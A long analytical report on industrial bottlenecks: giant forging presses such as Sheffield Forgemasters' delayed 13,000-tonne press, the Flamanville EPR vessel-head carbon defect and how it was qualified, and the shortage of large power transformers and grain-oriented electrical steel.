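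Chinese companies are still adding presses. In 2024 Huawei Zhongong installed a 16,500-tonne press in Tai'an for forgings of 200 to 300 tonnes, according to China Daily's *Tai'an firm installs Asia's largest open-die forging hydraulic press* (2024). In June 2026 Hongteng, a joint venture in Jiangsu, began production with a 16,000-tonne press, partly for nuclear parts. It is negotiating a further project with a 14,000-tonne press and a total cost of 3 billion yuan, according to Eastmoney's *宏腾新材1.6万吨快锻压机暨铸锻一体化产线投产* (2026). If the earlier Chinese presses are a guide, either company could take several years to supply the most demanding reactor parts.

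### Sheffield's press in storage

Sheffield Forgemasters, a British company with a 10,000-tonne press from the 1950s, tried to join the boom of 2008. After a two-year search for finance, it secured an £80 million government loan towards a 15,000-tonne press. It said it could supply reactor vessels within three years of installing the press, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear press confirmed for Sheffield Forgemasters*. A new government cancelled the loan in June 2010. Atomic Insights' *Reactor Vessel Forging Constraint Rapidly Disappearing* had predicted that Sheffield would be one of several new suppliers of the largest forgings within a few years. New suppliers did emerge in Asia, broadly as predicted, but Sheffield still lacks a larger press.

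The company tried again in April 2021, this time mainly for the Royal Navy's nuclear submarines. MTDCNC's *Sheffield Forgemasters invests more than £120 million* (2021) reported that it spent more than £120 million, with a loan from the Ministry of Defence, on a 13,000-tonne press from Mitsubishi Nagasaki Machinery in Japan. The chief executive, David Bond, doubted that the old press would last through the decades of defence work ahead. That August the ministry bought the whole company for £2.56 million.

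The press already existed, so Sheffield Forgemasters did not have to wait for one to be built. Workers in Japan took it apart and packed it into 488 packages, the heaviest weighing 255 tonnes. Loading took 14 days, the voyage 45 and unloading 12, according to the company's *Massive logistical effort brings UK’s largest forging press to Hull* (2022). In 2022, the company expected to commission the press in 2025.

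Sheffield Forgemasters had nowhere to put the press, however. In December 2023, contractors were still clearing Victorian forge and foundry buildings from the site. Machinery Market's *Forge project at Sheffield Forgemasters enters second phase* (2024) reported that they were driving piles for the new foundations by June 2024. They finished the foundations only in early 2026. Steelwork for the building began that spring, and the company expects to complete the frame by the end of 2026.

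The press is still in storage. The Swiss firm Presstrade is due to start installing it in July 2027 and to take 12 months, according to Sheffield Forgemasters (2025). Mitsubishi Nagasaki Machinery will then commission it. The first forging will therefore come in the second half of 2028 at the earliest, more than seven years after the purchase and about three years later than planned. The sea shipment and installation together take up only about a sixth of those seven years.

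In 2022 the ministry planned to invest up to £400 million in the project over ten years. The budget later rose to £900 million and then, in June 2025, to £1.3 billion. According to Sheffield Forgemasters' *Building for the Future*, the increase followed a rise in defence demand, and the company redesigned the forging line to include more furnaces, quench tanks and cranes. The money also pays for a 30,000-square-metre machine shop with 24 new machines. The press accounts for less than a tenth of the total.

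Parallel Parliament's *Sheffield Forgemasters* (2026) records a March 2026 answer in which a defence minister, Lord Coaker, told Parliament that the ministry had invested £542 million so far and that the programme was on budget and on schedule, with completion in 2033. He must have meant the revised schedule, because the original one had the press working in 2025.

Little of this delay was physically necessary. In Germany, Saarschmiede built a facility with a 12,000-tonne press in only two years, according to World Nuclear News' *New press for nuclear market*. In China, a contractor built a factory for AP1000 modules in 11 months, though it did not need the deep foundations that a giant press requires. AI could probably have helped Sheffield with design and scheduling, but not with the ministry's decision to enlarge the project halfway through.

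It is also unclear how much the new line will do for civil reactors. The company says it will support civil nuclear work, but submarines and warheads come first. Westinghouse has said that the largest AP1000 parts need a press of at least 15,000 tonnes, which would rule Sheffield out. However, Saarschmiede claimed that its 12,000-tonne press could handle every part of an AP1000, so a smaller press may be enough.

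### Le Creusot and Doosan

Framatome's forge at Le Creusot in France grew more modestly. In April 2009 Areva, then its owner, announced that it would raise capacity at the associated assembly plant from 1.7 to 2.7 EPR sets a year. The forge added a 9,000-tonne press in mid-2014 for ingots of 15 to 260 tonnes, but it relies on an older 11,300-tonne press for heavier ones. It later had to deal with quality failures in its past work.

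Doosan already had a 13,000-tonne press when it started up its 17,000-tonne one. It is a private company, but in 2010 state-controlled KEPCO gave it a $3.9 billion contract for equipment for four reactors in the United Arab Emirates. By mid-2017 Doosan had supplied 32 reactor vessels and 108 steam generators, and more were under construction. Steady orders kept its presses in use and its crews in practice, which a grant for a new press could not have done.

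Steady orders are hard to arrange. In 2021 Doosan was preparing to make forgings for a small-reactor project in Utah, but the project's backers cancelled it in 2023.

### Comparing the expansion times

| Press | Go-ahead | First ran | First nuclear milestone on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcoa, 50,000 US tons | early 1952 | May 1955 | none; made aircraft parts |
| China First Heavy Industries, 15,000 tonnes | before 2006 | December 2006 | AP1000 forging made July 2007; complete vessel June 2014 |
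| Shanghai Electric, 16,500 tonnes | probably 2006 | 2008 | AP1000 vessel after June 2014 |
| Erzhong, about 16,000 tonnes | probably 2006 | 2009 | clearance for CAP1400 pressuriser forgings, April 2013 |
| Sheffield Forgemasters, 13,000 tonnes | April 2021 | second half of 2028 at the earliest | no date yet |

Apart from Sheffield's, these presses took roughly as long to build as the second one at Muroran, which Japan Steel Works paid for itself. State money therefore seems to have more effect on whether a company expands than on how fast it builds. It also cannot replace experience. The Chinese companies spent longer learning to make AP1000 parts that were accepted than they had spent building their presses.

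### Who builds the presses

A giant press is itself a long-lead component, and few companies make one. The American makers of the 1950s are mostly gone, including Mesta, which built Alcoa's press and went bankrupt in 1983. Mitsubishi Nagasaki Machinery made Sheffield's press, and the German company SMS group still sells open-die presses. AIST's *Nakamura Signs FAC for Open-Die Forging Press From SMS group* (2026) describes one that SMS handed over in Japan in January 2026, which has only about a tenth of the force of Sheffield's. Craig Fisher, who directs Sheffield's programme, says that very few specialists have the experience to assemble a press the size of Sheffield's.

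Press makers in turn depend on heavy foundries such as Sheffield Forgemasters, which supplied parts for other companies' presses while its own main press aged. According to Foundry Management & Technology, SMS went to Sheffield for castings for a 12,500-tonne press, including the top of its frame, which the designers had first planned to make in three pieces. In 2016 the American press maker Ajax-Ceco ordered a frame from Sheffield that was almost 13 metres long and needed 550 tonnes of liquid steel. Sheffield Forgemasters (2016) expected to finish machining it in early 2017, about a year after winning the contract.

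Few companies make forging presses, largely because the presses last so long. The World Nuclear Association lists about twenty forging presses of 12,000 tonnes or more. If each lasts 60 years, like the older one in Shanghai, the world needs only one replacement every three years on average. Doubling the number of presses in two years would require building ten a year, thirty times the replacement rate. An industry that has shrunk to match replacement orders would struggle to increase its output that much, even if each press took only two years to build.

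In the last boom, six of the presses on the association's list started up in China, Japan and South Korea between the end of 2006 and 2010, raising the total by at least 40 per cent. On AI timescales, the economy would have at least quadrupled over the same four years. But presses could be added faster than they were then, because makers built those six to supply at most a few dozen expected reactors a year, and the Air Force's contractors built ten at once in the 1950s.

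A heavy engineering works can also make much of its own equipment, as China First Heavy Industries did with its 15,000-tonne press. If several works did the same at once, the shortage of specialist press makers would matter less. The works would still need enough experienced people to assemble the presses and make forgings that a regulator would accept.

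## Qualifying nuclear forgings: the Le Creusot defects and newer ways to make vessels

A forge with a new press and a trained crew must still qualify its products before a reactor can use them. Qualification can take far longer than forging, as it did for Flamanville 3, an EPR in northern France. The forge at Le Creusot made the two domed ends of the reactor's vessel in 2006 and 2007, but the French regulator did not approve the vessel until October 2018. Physical tests took up only a small part of those eleven years. For much of the rest, Areva, which owned the forge, kept building the vessel while disagreeing with the regulator about what to test.

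### How carbon collects in an ingot

Reactor vessel steel normally contains about 0.16 per cent carbon. More carbon makes the steel stronger but less tough, so cracks can spread more easily. Liquid steel holds more carbon than solid steel, so as an ingot freezes, carbon moves into the remaining liquid. The base of the ingot solidifies first and ends up with less carbon than average, while the top solidifies last and ends up with more, according to *Analysis of the consequences of the anomaly in the Flamanville EPR reactor* (2017) by ASN, then the French nuclear regulator, and IRSN, its technical adviser. Metallurgists call this unevenness segregation, and it tends to be worse in heavier ingots.

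The forge removes much of the carbon-rich steel when it cuts off the top of the ingot and, for a ring, punches out the middle. A dome has no hole in the middle, so the carbon-rich steel there stays in the part unless the forge plans its process to avoid this.

For its previous generation of large reactors, France made the domes from ingots of about 55 to 63 tonnes. The foundry controlled the direction in which they cooled, which kept the carbon-rich zone small and shallow. But those ingots were too small for the EPR's closure head, the removable lid of the vessel, which needed a disc 5.8 metres wide and 30 centimetres thick. Areva switched to a conventional ingot of 157 tonnes, according to ASN and IRSN's *Analysis of the procedure proposed by AREVA to prove adequate toughness* (2015). To streamline production, it used the same process for the bottom head, although that part was much thinner.

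The forge cut about 20 per cent off the top of each ingot, too little to remove all the carbon-rich steel. Areva expected some to remain and turned it towards the outside of the dome, where it planned no welds and expected milder temperature changes. Japan Steel Works also used conventional ingots for the same parts at Olkiluoto, but shaped the domes from the bottom and sides of the ingot, clear of the carbon-rich zone. Methods that already existed could therefore have prevented the defect at Flamanville.

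The French design code allows at most 0.22 per cent carbon in the finished part. At Flamanville, Areva eventually measured up to 0.314 per cent on the closure head and 0.298 per cent on the bottom head, or 43 and 35 per cent above the limit.

### Why the first tests missed it

The usual check on toughness is an impact test. A technician cuts a small notched bar from the steel, brings it to a set temperature and breaks it with a swinging hammer. The energy the bar absorbs, in joules, indicates how well the steel resists cracking. French rules accept 60 joules at 0 °C as sufficient proof of toughness.

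In late 2014 Areva reported results for six bars from near the centre of a spare dome, which Le Creusot had forged in the same way for an American project. The bars absorbed between 36 and 64 joules, with an average of 52. Bars from the area away from the centre, where manufacturers normally take samples, had averaged 238 joules, so the forge could easily pass its routine tests.

Areva had wanted to rely on the industry's own qualification procedure, which concentrates on the areas that matter most in use. On a dome, these are the inner face, which receives a stainless steel lining, and the edge, which is welded to the next part. French rules from 2005 required manufacturers to show that they had controlled variations throughout the part.

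The regulator asked about the centre of the domes in 2006, and Areva replied that a future file would deal with it. According to ASN's *Background to the discovery of the anomaly affecting the Flamanville EPR reactor*, the regulator reminded Areva in July 2007 that it needed more tests. Areva sent files in 2008 and 2010, but neither contained enough evidence, and the regulator repeated its demand in March 2011. Areva proposed a test programme in 2012 but still maintained that leftover segregation would have little effect on the steel's properties.

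The forge's chemical analyses during manufacture had already shown high carbon at the centre of the closure head, but ASN and IRSN report that nobody asked where it came from or what it might do. Areva could also have tested the steel it removed when it drilled the head's 107 holes for control rods and instruments. By the time it tested the spare dome, workers had installed the body of the vessel at Flamanville and welded it to the cooling pipes.

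### Cutting up three domes

Areva could not cut samples from the Flamanville domes without ruining them, so it cut up three others, two from the American project and one forged for Hinkley Point in England. It first had to show that these were close enough to the Flamanville domes by comparing the ingots, the forging, the heat treatment and the carbon on the surface.

Technicians mapped the carbon on each dome with an instrument that vaporises a speck of steel and measures the light it gives off. They cut each dome in half to see how deep the carbon went, then cut the affected area into blocks 40 centimetres across and sliced the blocks at several depths. After mapping each slice, they took test bars from where the carbon was highest. Laboratories in Germany, Belgium and Britain measured how the steel stretched, broke and resisted cracks at different temperatures. The inspection company Bureau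 Veritas watched most of the work on the regulator's behalf, which took about 2,300 person-days.

Early results showed that the carbon extended past half the thickness of one of the American domes, so during 2016 Areva added that dome to a test programme that had begun with two domes. It still did most of the testing within the year and submitted its case on 16 December 2016.

The case rested on a comparison between the toughness of the steel and the stress on a possible crack. ASN's *Flamanville 3 EPR reactor pressure vessel anomaly* (2017) gives the formula:

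reserve factor = toughness ÷ (safety factor × stress)

A reserve factor above 1 means that a crack should not start to spread, with the safety margin included. Inspectors had found no cracks in the domes, so Areva assumed one 10 millimetres deep, about the smallest that inspectors could reliably detect. It then calculated the stress from sudden heating or cooling in normal operation and in accidents. In one group of accidents, the bottom head's reserve factor fell from 2.3 with the intended steel to 1.1 with the steel it actually had. IRSN's own calculations supported Areva's.

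The engineers also had to allow for 60 years of heat, which can make steel more brittle as phosphorus moves to the boundaries between its crystals. EDF, the utility that owns the plant, planned to simulate those 60 years by keeping samples at 375 °C for about four and a half years. Nobody had studied this kind of ageing in heavily segregated vessel steel, and the regulator's experts worried that such a high temperature might not reproduce what happens in a reactor, which runs at no more than 330 °C. EDF agreed to keep a second batch at 350 °C for about 17 years. The regulator let the reactor start while the tests continued.

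### A new head for a reactor that had barely run

ASN (2017) concluded that both heads were strong enough to use, subject to conditions. The bottom head could stay if EDF regularly inspected it for cracks. The closure head might be impossible to inspect in the same way because of its holes and fittings, so EDF could not use it after 31 December 2024. ASN did not think a crack was likely before then. World Nuclear News' *EDF 'aims to prove' Flamanville 3 reactor cap can stay* reported that EDF hoped to show that regular maintenance would make replacement unnecessary. On 9 October 2018 ASN authorised the vessel and kept the deadline for the closure head.

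The reactor then fell so far behind schedule that EDF would have had to replace the head soon after start-up. Framatome, which had taken over Areva's reactor business, asked to wait until the first refuelling. ASN agreed in May 2023, because the old head would still spend less time in use than it had expected in 2018, and EDF would avoid an extra shutdown. The reactor started up in September 2024. It was due to stop on 26 September 2026 for almost a year of work, including replacing the head, according to Boursorama's *Nucléaire : l'EPR de Flamanville à l'arrêt samedi pour sa première inspection approfondie* (2026).

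Areva had estimated that designing, ordering and making a new closure head would take 71 months, and fitting it up to nine more. A new bottom head would have taken 86 months, because workers would have had to break out part of the building and send the vessel back to the factory. Work on the new closure head had begun by October 2017. As of March 2023, delivery was due in October 2024, according to World Nuclear News' *ASN allows longer use of Flamanville EPR vessel head*. The head reached the site in June 2026, at least 103 months after work began. Permission to use the original head for longer may have made delivery less urgent.

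Forging probably accounts for little of this, since Japan Steel Works made a larger EPR part in 11 months. EDF also needed permission to swap the heads, which it requested in July 2024. ASNR's *Décision n° CODEP-DCN-2026-025339* (2026) granted it in April 2026, 21 months after the request but only 30 days after EDF sent its last supporting documents. ASNR is the regulator created by the 2025 merger of ASN and IRSN.

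### Irregular records and the checks of 2016

After the carbon defect became public in April 2015, the regulator asked Areva to review the forge's past work. The first review went back only to 2010, and the regulator found it too superficial. In early 2016 Areva found internal files that staff had marked, usually with a double slash. Some of these files recorded departures from the rules, or results that differed from those in the reports for customers and regulators.

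One of these files, on the Flamanville closure head, listed impact results of 52, 96 and 32 joules at −20 °C, marked "unofficial results", while the official report gave 102, 96 and 92. The lower figures also met the code, so there was no obvious reason to leave them out. In 2017 ASN and IRSN wrote that the excess carbon itself came from a poor technical assessment, not concealment. Bernard Laponche, a French critic of nuclear power, disagreed and blamed a decade of technical errors and concealment by Areva and EDF (*Commentaire sur le projet de décision de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire*, 2018). The forge clearly withheld some results, but the known history of the carbon fits a poor assessment better, because the regulator had raised the question openly in 2006 and Areva repeatedly put off answering it.

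Areva decided to reread every surviving manufacturing file, checking more than a hundred points in each. It also repeated some of the tests on the Flamanville domes with independent observers present, and the results met the code. The regulator's experts acknowledged that inspectors could still miss something among so many documents.

The defect also raised doubts about reactors already running. EDF told the regulator that some steam generators at 18 of its 58 reactors might have bottom heads with too much carbon, Nuclear Engineering International reported. Le Creusot had made some of these heads, and Japan Casting & Forging Corporation, a separate company from Japan Steel Works, had made those at 12 of the reactors. In October 2016 the regulator ordered EDF to shut five reactors early for checks. EDF restarted them after showing that the steel was tough enough, and operators had to limit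 how fast they heated or cooled it.

### Where the eleven years went

| Period | What happened | Main cause of the time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Areva forges the domes and argues with the regulator about what to test | disagreement over the rules |
| 2012–2014 | The two sides agree on a spare dome and Areva tests it | planning and physical tests |
| 2015 | Areva and the regulator agree how to judge the domes | analysis and regulatory judgement |
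| 2016 | Areva cuts up and tests three domes | physical tests |
| December 2016–October 2017 | Experts review the results, the public comments and the regulator gives its opinion | analysis and regulatory judgement |
| October 2017–October 2018 | Areva applies and the regulator authorises the vessel | regulatory procedure |
| Alongside operation | EDF ages steel samples for about 4.5 and 17 years | physical tests |

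It took at least seven years to find the defect and almost four more to investigate it and reach a decision. The main test programme took about one of those years. Better analysis could have shortened some of the remaining time, especially if someone had followed up the carbon readings from the forge. But until 2012 the main obstacle was that Areva had not agreed to do the tests.

The vessel did not delay the reactor. When the regulator authorised the vessel in 2018, EDF expected to start the reactor a year later, but other problems delayed startup until 2024. On a faster project, the same dispute could easily have been on the critical path.

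### Smaller forgings and reactors without them

The oldest way to avoid giant forgings is to weld smaller pieces together. Most of France's 900-megawatt reactors originally had closure heads that manufacturers cut from rolled plates of about 45 tonnes. Regulators accept vessels made this way, but each new design needs approval. The drawback is the extra welds. In 2006 the French regulator asked for a closer look at a one-piece closure head for the EPR because it would eliminate a weld. Carbon also segregates less in smaller ingots. In earlier French domes, carbon exceeded the intended level by at most 20 to 25 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in the domes forged for the EPR, although the controlled cooling of the earlier ingots explains part of the difference.

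Other reactors do not need a thick vessel. Canada's CANDU holds its fuel and high-pressure water in several hundred narrow tubes, though it still needs large steam generators. The design has run for decades in Canada, South Korea, Romania and elsewhere. Reactors cooled by liquid sodium or molten salt run near atmospheric pressure, so their vessels can have much thinner walls. The American company TerraPower is building a sodium-cooled reactor, Natrium, in Wyoming. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission completed its safety evaluation for the construction permit in December 2025, but TerraPower also needs an operating licence. These designs avoid the shortage of forgings but have other difficulties, such as handling sodium, which burns in air.

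Small water-cooled reactors still need forgings, but more plants can make them. The first BWRX-300 is under construction at Darlington, Ontario, under a licence the Canadian regulator granted in April 2025. Its owner needs a further licence to operate it. A BWRX-300 produces 300 megawatts and an AP1000 about 1,100, so a buyer would need almost four small vessels to replace one large one. Switching to small reactors would relieve the few forges with the largest presses, but could create a new queue at medium-sized forges and at the factories that weld the vessels.

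### Faster welds and parts from powder

Welders normally join thick vessel sections by filling a groove with many thin layers of metal, and they have to keep the steel hot while they work. An electron-beam welding machine fires a narrow stream of electrons that melts the steel through its full thickness in one pass. Air scatters the beam, so the work needs a vacuum. Older machines enclosed the whole part in a vacuum chamber, but newer ones can seal off just the area around the joint.

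In February 2024 Sheffield Forgemasters announced that it had used a local vacuum to weld a full-size demonstration vessel for a small reactor. The vessel was three metres across with walls 200 millimetres thick. The company completed four welds in less than 24 hours, work that it said would normally take about a year. If that saving held in production, it would eliminate much of the two to three years that Mitsubishi Heavy Industries needed to make a vessel from finished forgings, but it would not shorten the time needed to make the forgings.

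The demonstration showed that the welds could be made quickly. To meet the design code and satisfy the regulator, a company that wants to use them in a reactor has to show that they stay tough under radiation and heat, and that inspectors can find any flaws. No commercial power reactor yet uses a vessel made this way.

Powder metallurgy needs neither an ingot nor a forging press. The manufacturer fills a steel can shaped like the part with fine metal powder and removes the air. It then heats the can in a furnace full of high-pressure gas until the grains bond into solid metal, a process called hot isostatic pressing. Each grain solidifies in a fraction of a second when the powder is made, so carbon has no time to travel far. In principle, this prevents the uneven carbon found in Le Creusot's forgings.

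ASME has accepted one stainless steel made this way for the most demanding class of nuclear parts. The steel in vessel walls is harder to qualify because oxygen on the surface of the powder can make the finished metal less tough. The largest of these furnaces are also only about two metres wide inside, so a manufacturer would have to press the EPR's 4.7-metre-wide closure head in sections and weld them together. The Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body, and Nuclear AMRC have worked on combining powder parts with electron-beam welds in a two-thirds-scale vessel for a small reactor. They aimed to cut manufacturing time to under a year. Like Sheffield's vessel, it is a demonstrator, and the regulator's questions about ageing are still unanswered.

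### Is qualification worth the wait?

Flamanville gives some support to the view that qualification wastes time. After years of argument and tests that destroyed three domes, the regulator decided that the original parts were strong enough. EDF is still replacing the closure head, although it has run for two years and nobody has found a crack in it. The reactor would probably have run just as safely over those two years if Areva had skipped the extra tests.

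But nobody could have known that without the tests. Laponche and Labrousse (2026), in *The shocking story of the Flamanville 3 lid*, point out that the safety case for an EPR assumes the vessel cannot break, so the plant has no defence if it does. The steel therefore has to be impeccable. The regulator's experts made much the same point in 2017, when they accepted the calculations but found that these could not fully make up for steel below the expected quality. A margin of 10 per cent on top of the required safety factor is enough only if the calculations are right and no larger crack forms.

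Checking is even more important when the method is new, as it was at Le Creusot. Areva had changed the size and type of ingot for its domes and assumed that testing them in the usual places would be enough. A company that welds vessels in a day or presses them from powder could make a similar mistake, and a faster factory would make more faulty parts before anyone noticed.

Checking also cost so much at Flamanville because it came so late. From January 2008 the regulator would not let Areva pour steel for new parts until Areva had submitted an acceptable test file. The domes already existed by then, so the rule did not apply to them. The files improved, and by 2009 the two sides had agreed on a format for replacement steam generators. With the newer methods, companies could avoid most of the delay by settling the test plan before production and cutting up the first part they make for testing,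 provided the regulator again allowed a reactor to start before the longest ageing tests had finished.

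## Large power transformers and their electrical steel since 2021

American buyers could get a large power transformer in about a year in 2021, but by 2025 they faced waits of two to three years. Most of the extra time was spent in a queue. The slowest purely physical step in making a transformer takes a week or two, and the work requires neither a giant press nor a nuclear regulator's approval. Manufacturers can open a new transformer factory about three years after announcing it, but they announced the largest new American ones only in 2024 or later.

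### From drawings to delivery

A transformer has two coils of insulated copper wire around a steel core. Alternating current in the first coil keeps reversing the core's magnetism, which produces a voltage in the second coil. If the second coil has ten times as many turns as the first, its voltage is ten times as high.

Work on a large power transformer starts with a design for one buyer, who specifies the voltages, power rating and acceptable losses. Designers balance the price of copper and steel against the electricity the transformer will waste over its life. They also have to keep it small and light enough to reach the site, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *The Effect of Imports of Transformers and Transformer Components* (2020), a US Commerce Department investigation. Skilled workers still do much of the work by hand because factories often build only one or two transformers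 to each design, according to Doble Engineering's *Core-Form Transformer Manufacturing Process*.

The core consists of thousands of steel sheets, each about a quarter of a millimetre thick. A solid core would waste far more energy as heat, because currents would circulate inside it. Machines cut the sheets, and workers stack them by hand with overlapping joints, which reduce losses and noise. A hydraulic platform then tips the finished core upright, according to Siemens' *Power transformers from 30 to over 1300 MVA*, a company brochure.

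Meanwhile, other workers wind the coils on large lathes, guiding the copper into place as the coil turns and leaving channels for cooling oil between the layers. A misplaced turn or damaged insulation can cause a short circuit years later. The crew then lowers the coils over the legs of the core and connects them.

The insulation is mostly paper and pressed board, which absorb moisture from the air and insulate poorly when damp. The factory therefore dries the core and coils by heating them in a vacuum. When hot air supplies the heat, drying a 220-kilovolt transformer can take more than seven days, and larger units take longer, according to Your Electrical Guide, an engineering website. Many factories use a quicker method, in which hot solvent vapour warms the insulation by condensing on it. The steel tank has to be ready before the drying ends, or the insulation will start to absorb water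 again.

Workers lower the dried assembly into the tank, pump in oil under vacuum and let it soak into the paper insulation. Testers then check the voltage ratio and the losses, and apply voltages well above the normal level, including pulses that simulate lightning. If the insulation fails, the factory has to open the tank, repair the fault and dry the assembly again.

A finished large power transformer can weigh up to 450 tonnes. Before transport, a crew usually drains the oil and removes the outer fittings, then loads the tank onto a ship, a special rail wagon or a multi-axle trailer. At the site, another crew reassembles, refills and retests the transformer.

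As a rough guide, stacking the core, filling the tank and testing each take days, drying takes a week or two, and winding takes several weeks. Design, the buyer's approval of the drawings and the purchase of materials can take months, though a repeat order avoids much of the design work.

Before the pandemic, buyers waited 30 to 60 weeks from order to delivery, depending on the transformer's size and whether they were reordering a proven design, Power Magazine reported. Those waits set an upper limit on how long an order takes without the added queue, so queueing made up more than half of the 128-week average wait in mid-2025, and more than three-quarters for a design that once took 30 weeks.

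Better technology could speed up the drying or winding of a transformer, but this would hardly shorten the buyer's total wait while the queue lasted more than a year. A reactor vessel, by contrast, takes years to manufacture.

### The shortage in figures

Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) reports the 128-week average from a survey of the second quarter of 2025. Generator step-up transformers averaged 143 weeks. American demand for them had risen by 274 per cent since 2019, mostly because each new solar or wind farm needs one. Demand for other power transformers had risen by 116 per cent. The survey also includes units well below 100 MVA, so the average for large power transformers alone was probably higher.

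Wood Mackenzie estimated that demand for power transformers in 2025 was 39 per cent above supply. For step-up transformers, demand was twice the supply.

If supply matched demand in 2019, with both at 100, then by 2025 demand for power transformers was 216 and supply was 216 ÷ 1.39, or about 155. For step-up transformers, demand was 374 and supply was half that, or 187. Supply therefore grew by about 8 per cent a year for power transformers and 11 per cent for step-up transformers, compared with the 41 per cent a year needed by an economy that doubles every two years.

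Much of the extra supply came from abroad. When the Bureau of Industry and Security investigated in 2020, imports made up over 80 per cent of the large power transformers that Americans bought, and only six companies made them in the United States. Transformer imports doubled between 2019 and 2025, according to *America Makes The Wrong Steel For Its Transformer Supply Chain* (Alimento, 2026). Importing added supply faster than building American factories would have, but it could work only while foreign factories had spare capacity.

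Transformer prices also rose. Power Magazine reported increases since 2019 of 77 per cent for power transformers and 45 per cent for step-up units. After inflation, the rise was about 75 per cent worldwide, according to the IEA's *Rising component prices and supply chain pressures*, but about 40 per cent in American data for 2020 to 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers*. The two figures cover different markets and years. Higher prices gave manufacturers a reason to build more.

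### Is the shortage easing?

In the second quarter of 2025, the average wait fell by ten weeks for power transformers and by four weeks for step-up transformers. Wood Mackenzie expected the annual shortage of step-up transformers to shrink from more than 700 in 2025 to 140 in 2030, because new factories would open and the US government had cut its support for renewable energy.

A year later the consultancy Rystad Energy also saw signs of relief. According to Power Peak Digest's *Global transformer supply constraints show signs of easing*, Rystad found that lead times and prices had largely stopped rising and that the longest waits could begin to ease within 12 months. But buyers in Europe and North America still waited more than two years for units of 100 MVA or more, and in some cases three to six years.

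Other reports from 2026 describe similarly long waits for the largest units. In January the head of Hitachi Energy, the world's biggest transformer maker, told S&P Global that customers still waited up to 40 months. In May ESS News reported four-year waits, citing analysts at PwC. According to Alimento, some utilities were placing orders five years ahead.

The good and bad news about lead times can both be true. Quotes of four years or more are for the largest or most specialised transformers from the busiest makers, while the averages include smaller units. Waits can also stay long after the queue stops growing. By Little's law, a factory that takes in as many orders as it completes will keep quoting the same wait.

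Some of the demand may also be temporary, because buyers order earlier when waits get longer. Suppose utilities need 100 transformers a year and delivery takes one year, so they order 100 a year. If the wait suddenly grows to three years, they have to order the next three years' transformers at once, so orders triple for a year even though annual need hasn't changed. Orders then fall back to 100. ESS News reports that some developers even pay extra for factory slots before they have chosen a site. It is hard to tell from the order books how much of this demand will last.

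Forecasts for 2030 differ mainly because they assume different demand. A Johns Hopkins University study projects that the United States will be almost 15 per cent short of transformers over the next four years if demand grows quickly, but will have enough if it grows modestly (Tuddenham, 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*). With fast growth, a trade disruption would raise the shortage to about 25 per cent.

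*Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (Yao and Dvorkin, 2026) probably measures the wrong limit on production. It uses the supply of raw materials because consistent data on factories were lacking. In its model, copper runs short first, from 2027. It estimates a total American shortfall of up to 274 gigavolt-amperes (GVA, or thousands of MVA) by 2030, including inverters and other grid equipment. Filling all of it with the most copper-intensive equipment studied, at 519 tonnes per GVA, would take about 142,000 tonnes of copper. The world refines roughly 200 times as much every year, so a transformer maker with customers willing to pay more could probably outbid other users. A shortage of suitable copper wire is more plausible, because few plants can make wire to the required specification, and manufacturers told Wood Mackenzie that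 such a shortage was holding them back.

### Factories that buyers do not use

The shortage is much worse in some countries than in others. In 2025, more than 260 companies worldwide owned about 400 power transformer plants, with a combined capacity of 4,700 GVA a year. Rystad found spare capacity in Turkey, China, South Korea and India. JSHP, a Chinese manufacturer, reportedly delivered 765-kilovolt transformers to the United States within a year, while some European and American factories quoted three to six years.

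If that account is right, a company can design, build and ship even one of the most demanding transformers in about 12 months. An American buyer who waits four years is therefore waiting for a particular group of approved suppliers. Patrick Tarver, the transformer broker, made much the same complaint about utilities' vendor lists.

Some buyers have good reasons to avoid Chinese suppliers. In 2020 the American president declared foreign equipment in the bulk power system a threat to national security, because a single large transformer can serve many customers. Tariffs have since raised the price of imports, and rules on federal tax credits limit the use of Chinese equipment. Europe has been more willing to import. Suppliers from outside the region now provide about 42 per cent of its imported power transformers, and Chinese sales there have risen sharply.

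An AI-driven boom would quickly use up this spare capacity. Companies added about 90 GVA of capacity worldwide in 2025, and Rystad expected them to add almost 200 GVA more in 2026. Together, these additions equal about 6 per cent of total capacity.

### Grain-oriented electrical steel

Buyers are queuing for transformers, and manufacturers may in turn be queuing for the steel in the cores. The magnetism in a transformer core reverses 100 or 120 times a second, and each reversal wastes some energy as heat. Grain-oriented electrical steel wastes less because its crystals are aligned so that the sheet is easiest to magnetise along its length.

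The steelmaker melts iron with about 3.2 per cent silicon, which reduces stray currents, and rolls it into thin strip. It then heats large coils of the strip to around 1,200 °C in a cycle lasting several days. Tiny particles in the steel stop most crystals from growing, but a few that point in the right direction grow through the rest until they fill the sheet. If the mill gets the particles or the heating wrong, the wrong crystals grow and the steel is of little use for efficient transformers. For the best grades, a laser or another tool then scores fine lines on the surface to reduce losses further.

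The days in the furnace set a minimum production time but do not limit total output, because a mill can run many furnaces at once. Controlling the whole process accurately enough is difficult, and few companies can do it. The main producers include Nippon Steel and JFE in Japan, POSCO in South Korea, Baowu in China, thyssenkrupp in Germany and NLMK in Russia.

The United States has one producer of electrical steel for transformers, Cleveland-Cliffs. Its chief executive, Lourenco Goncalves, told S&P Global (2021) that the previous owner, AK Steel, had been ready to close the main plant, Butler Works in Pennsylvania. He decided to keep it open after buying AK Steel. In 2020, however, the Bureau of Industry and Security still reported that he might close it, because years of cheap imports had made the business unprofitable. The price of the steel doubled over the next four years.

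According to Chopra and Boucher's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, steelmakers cut production early in the pandemic because they expected demand for transformers to fall, and then struggled to increase it again. In the 2020 investigation, electrical steel made up about a quarter of the cost of producing a transformer. If its price doubled, that cost would therefore rise by about 25 per cent, or roughly a third of the total rise in transformer prices.

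American tariffs have lengthened the supply chain without bringing much production home. Imports of electrical steel fell by 56 per cent in 2019, after the government put a 25 per cent tariff on it. But factories could avoid the tariff by importing finished cores from Canada and Mexico, neither of which makes the steel. Imports of cores grew from $22 million in 2015 to $167 million in 2019, so the tariff protected Butler Works from foreign steel but sent some of its customers abroad. Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that a 20 MVA transformer built in the United States would cost $1.41 million with imported steel and $1.36 million with an imported core.

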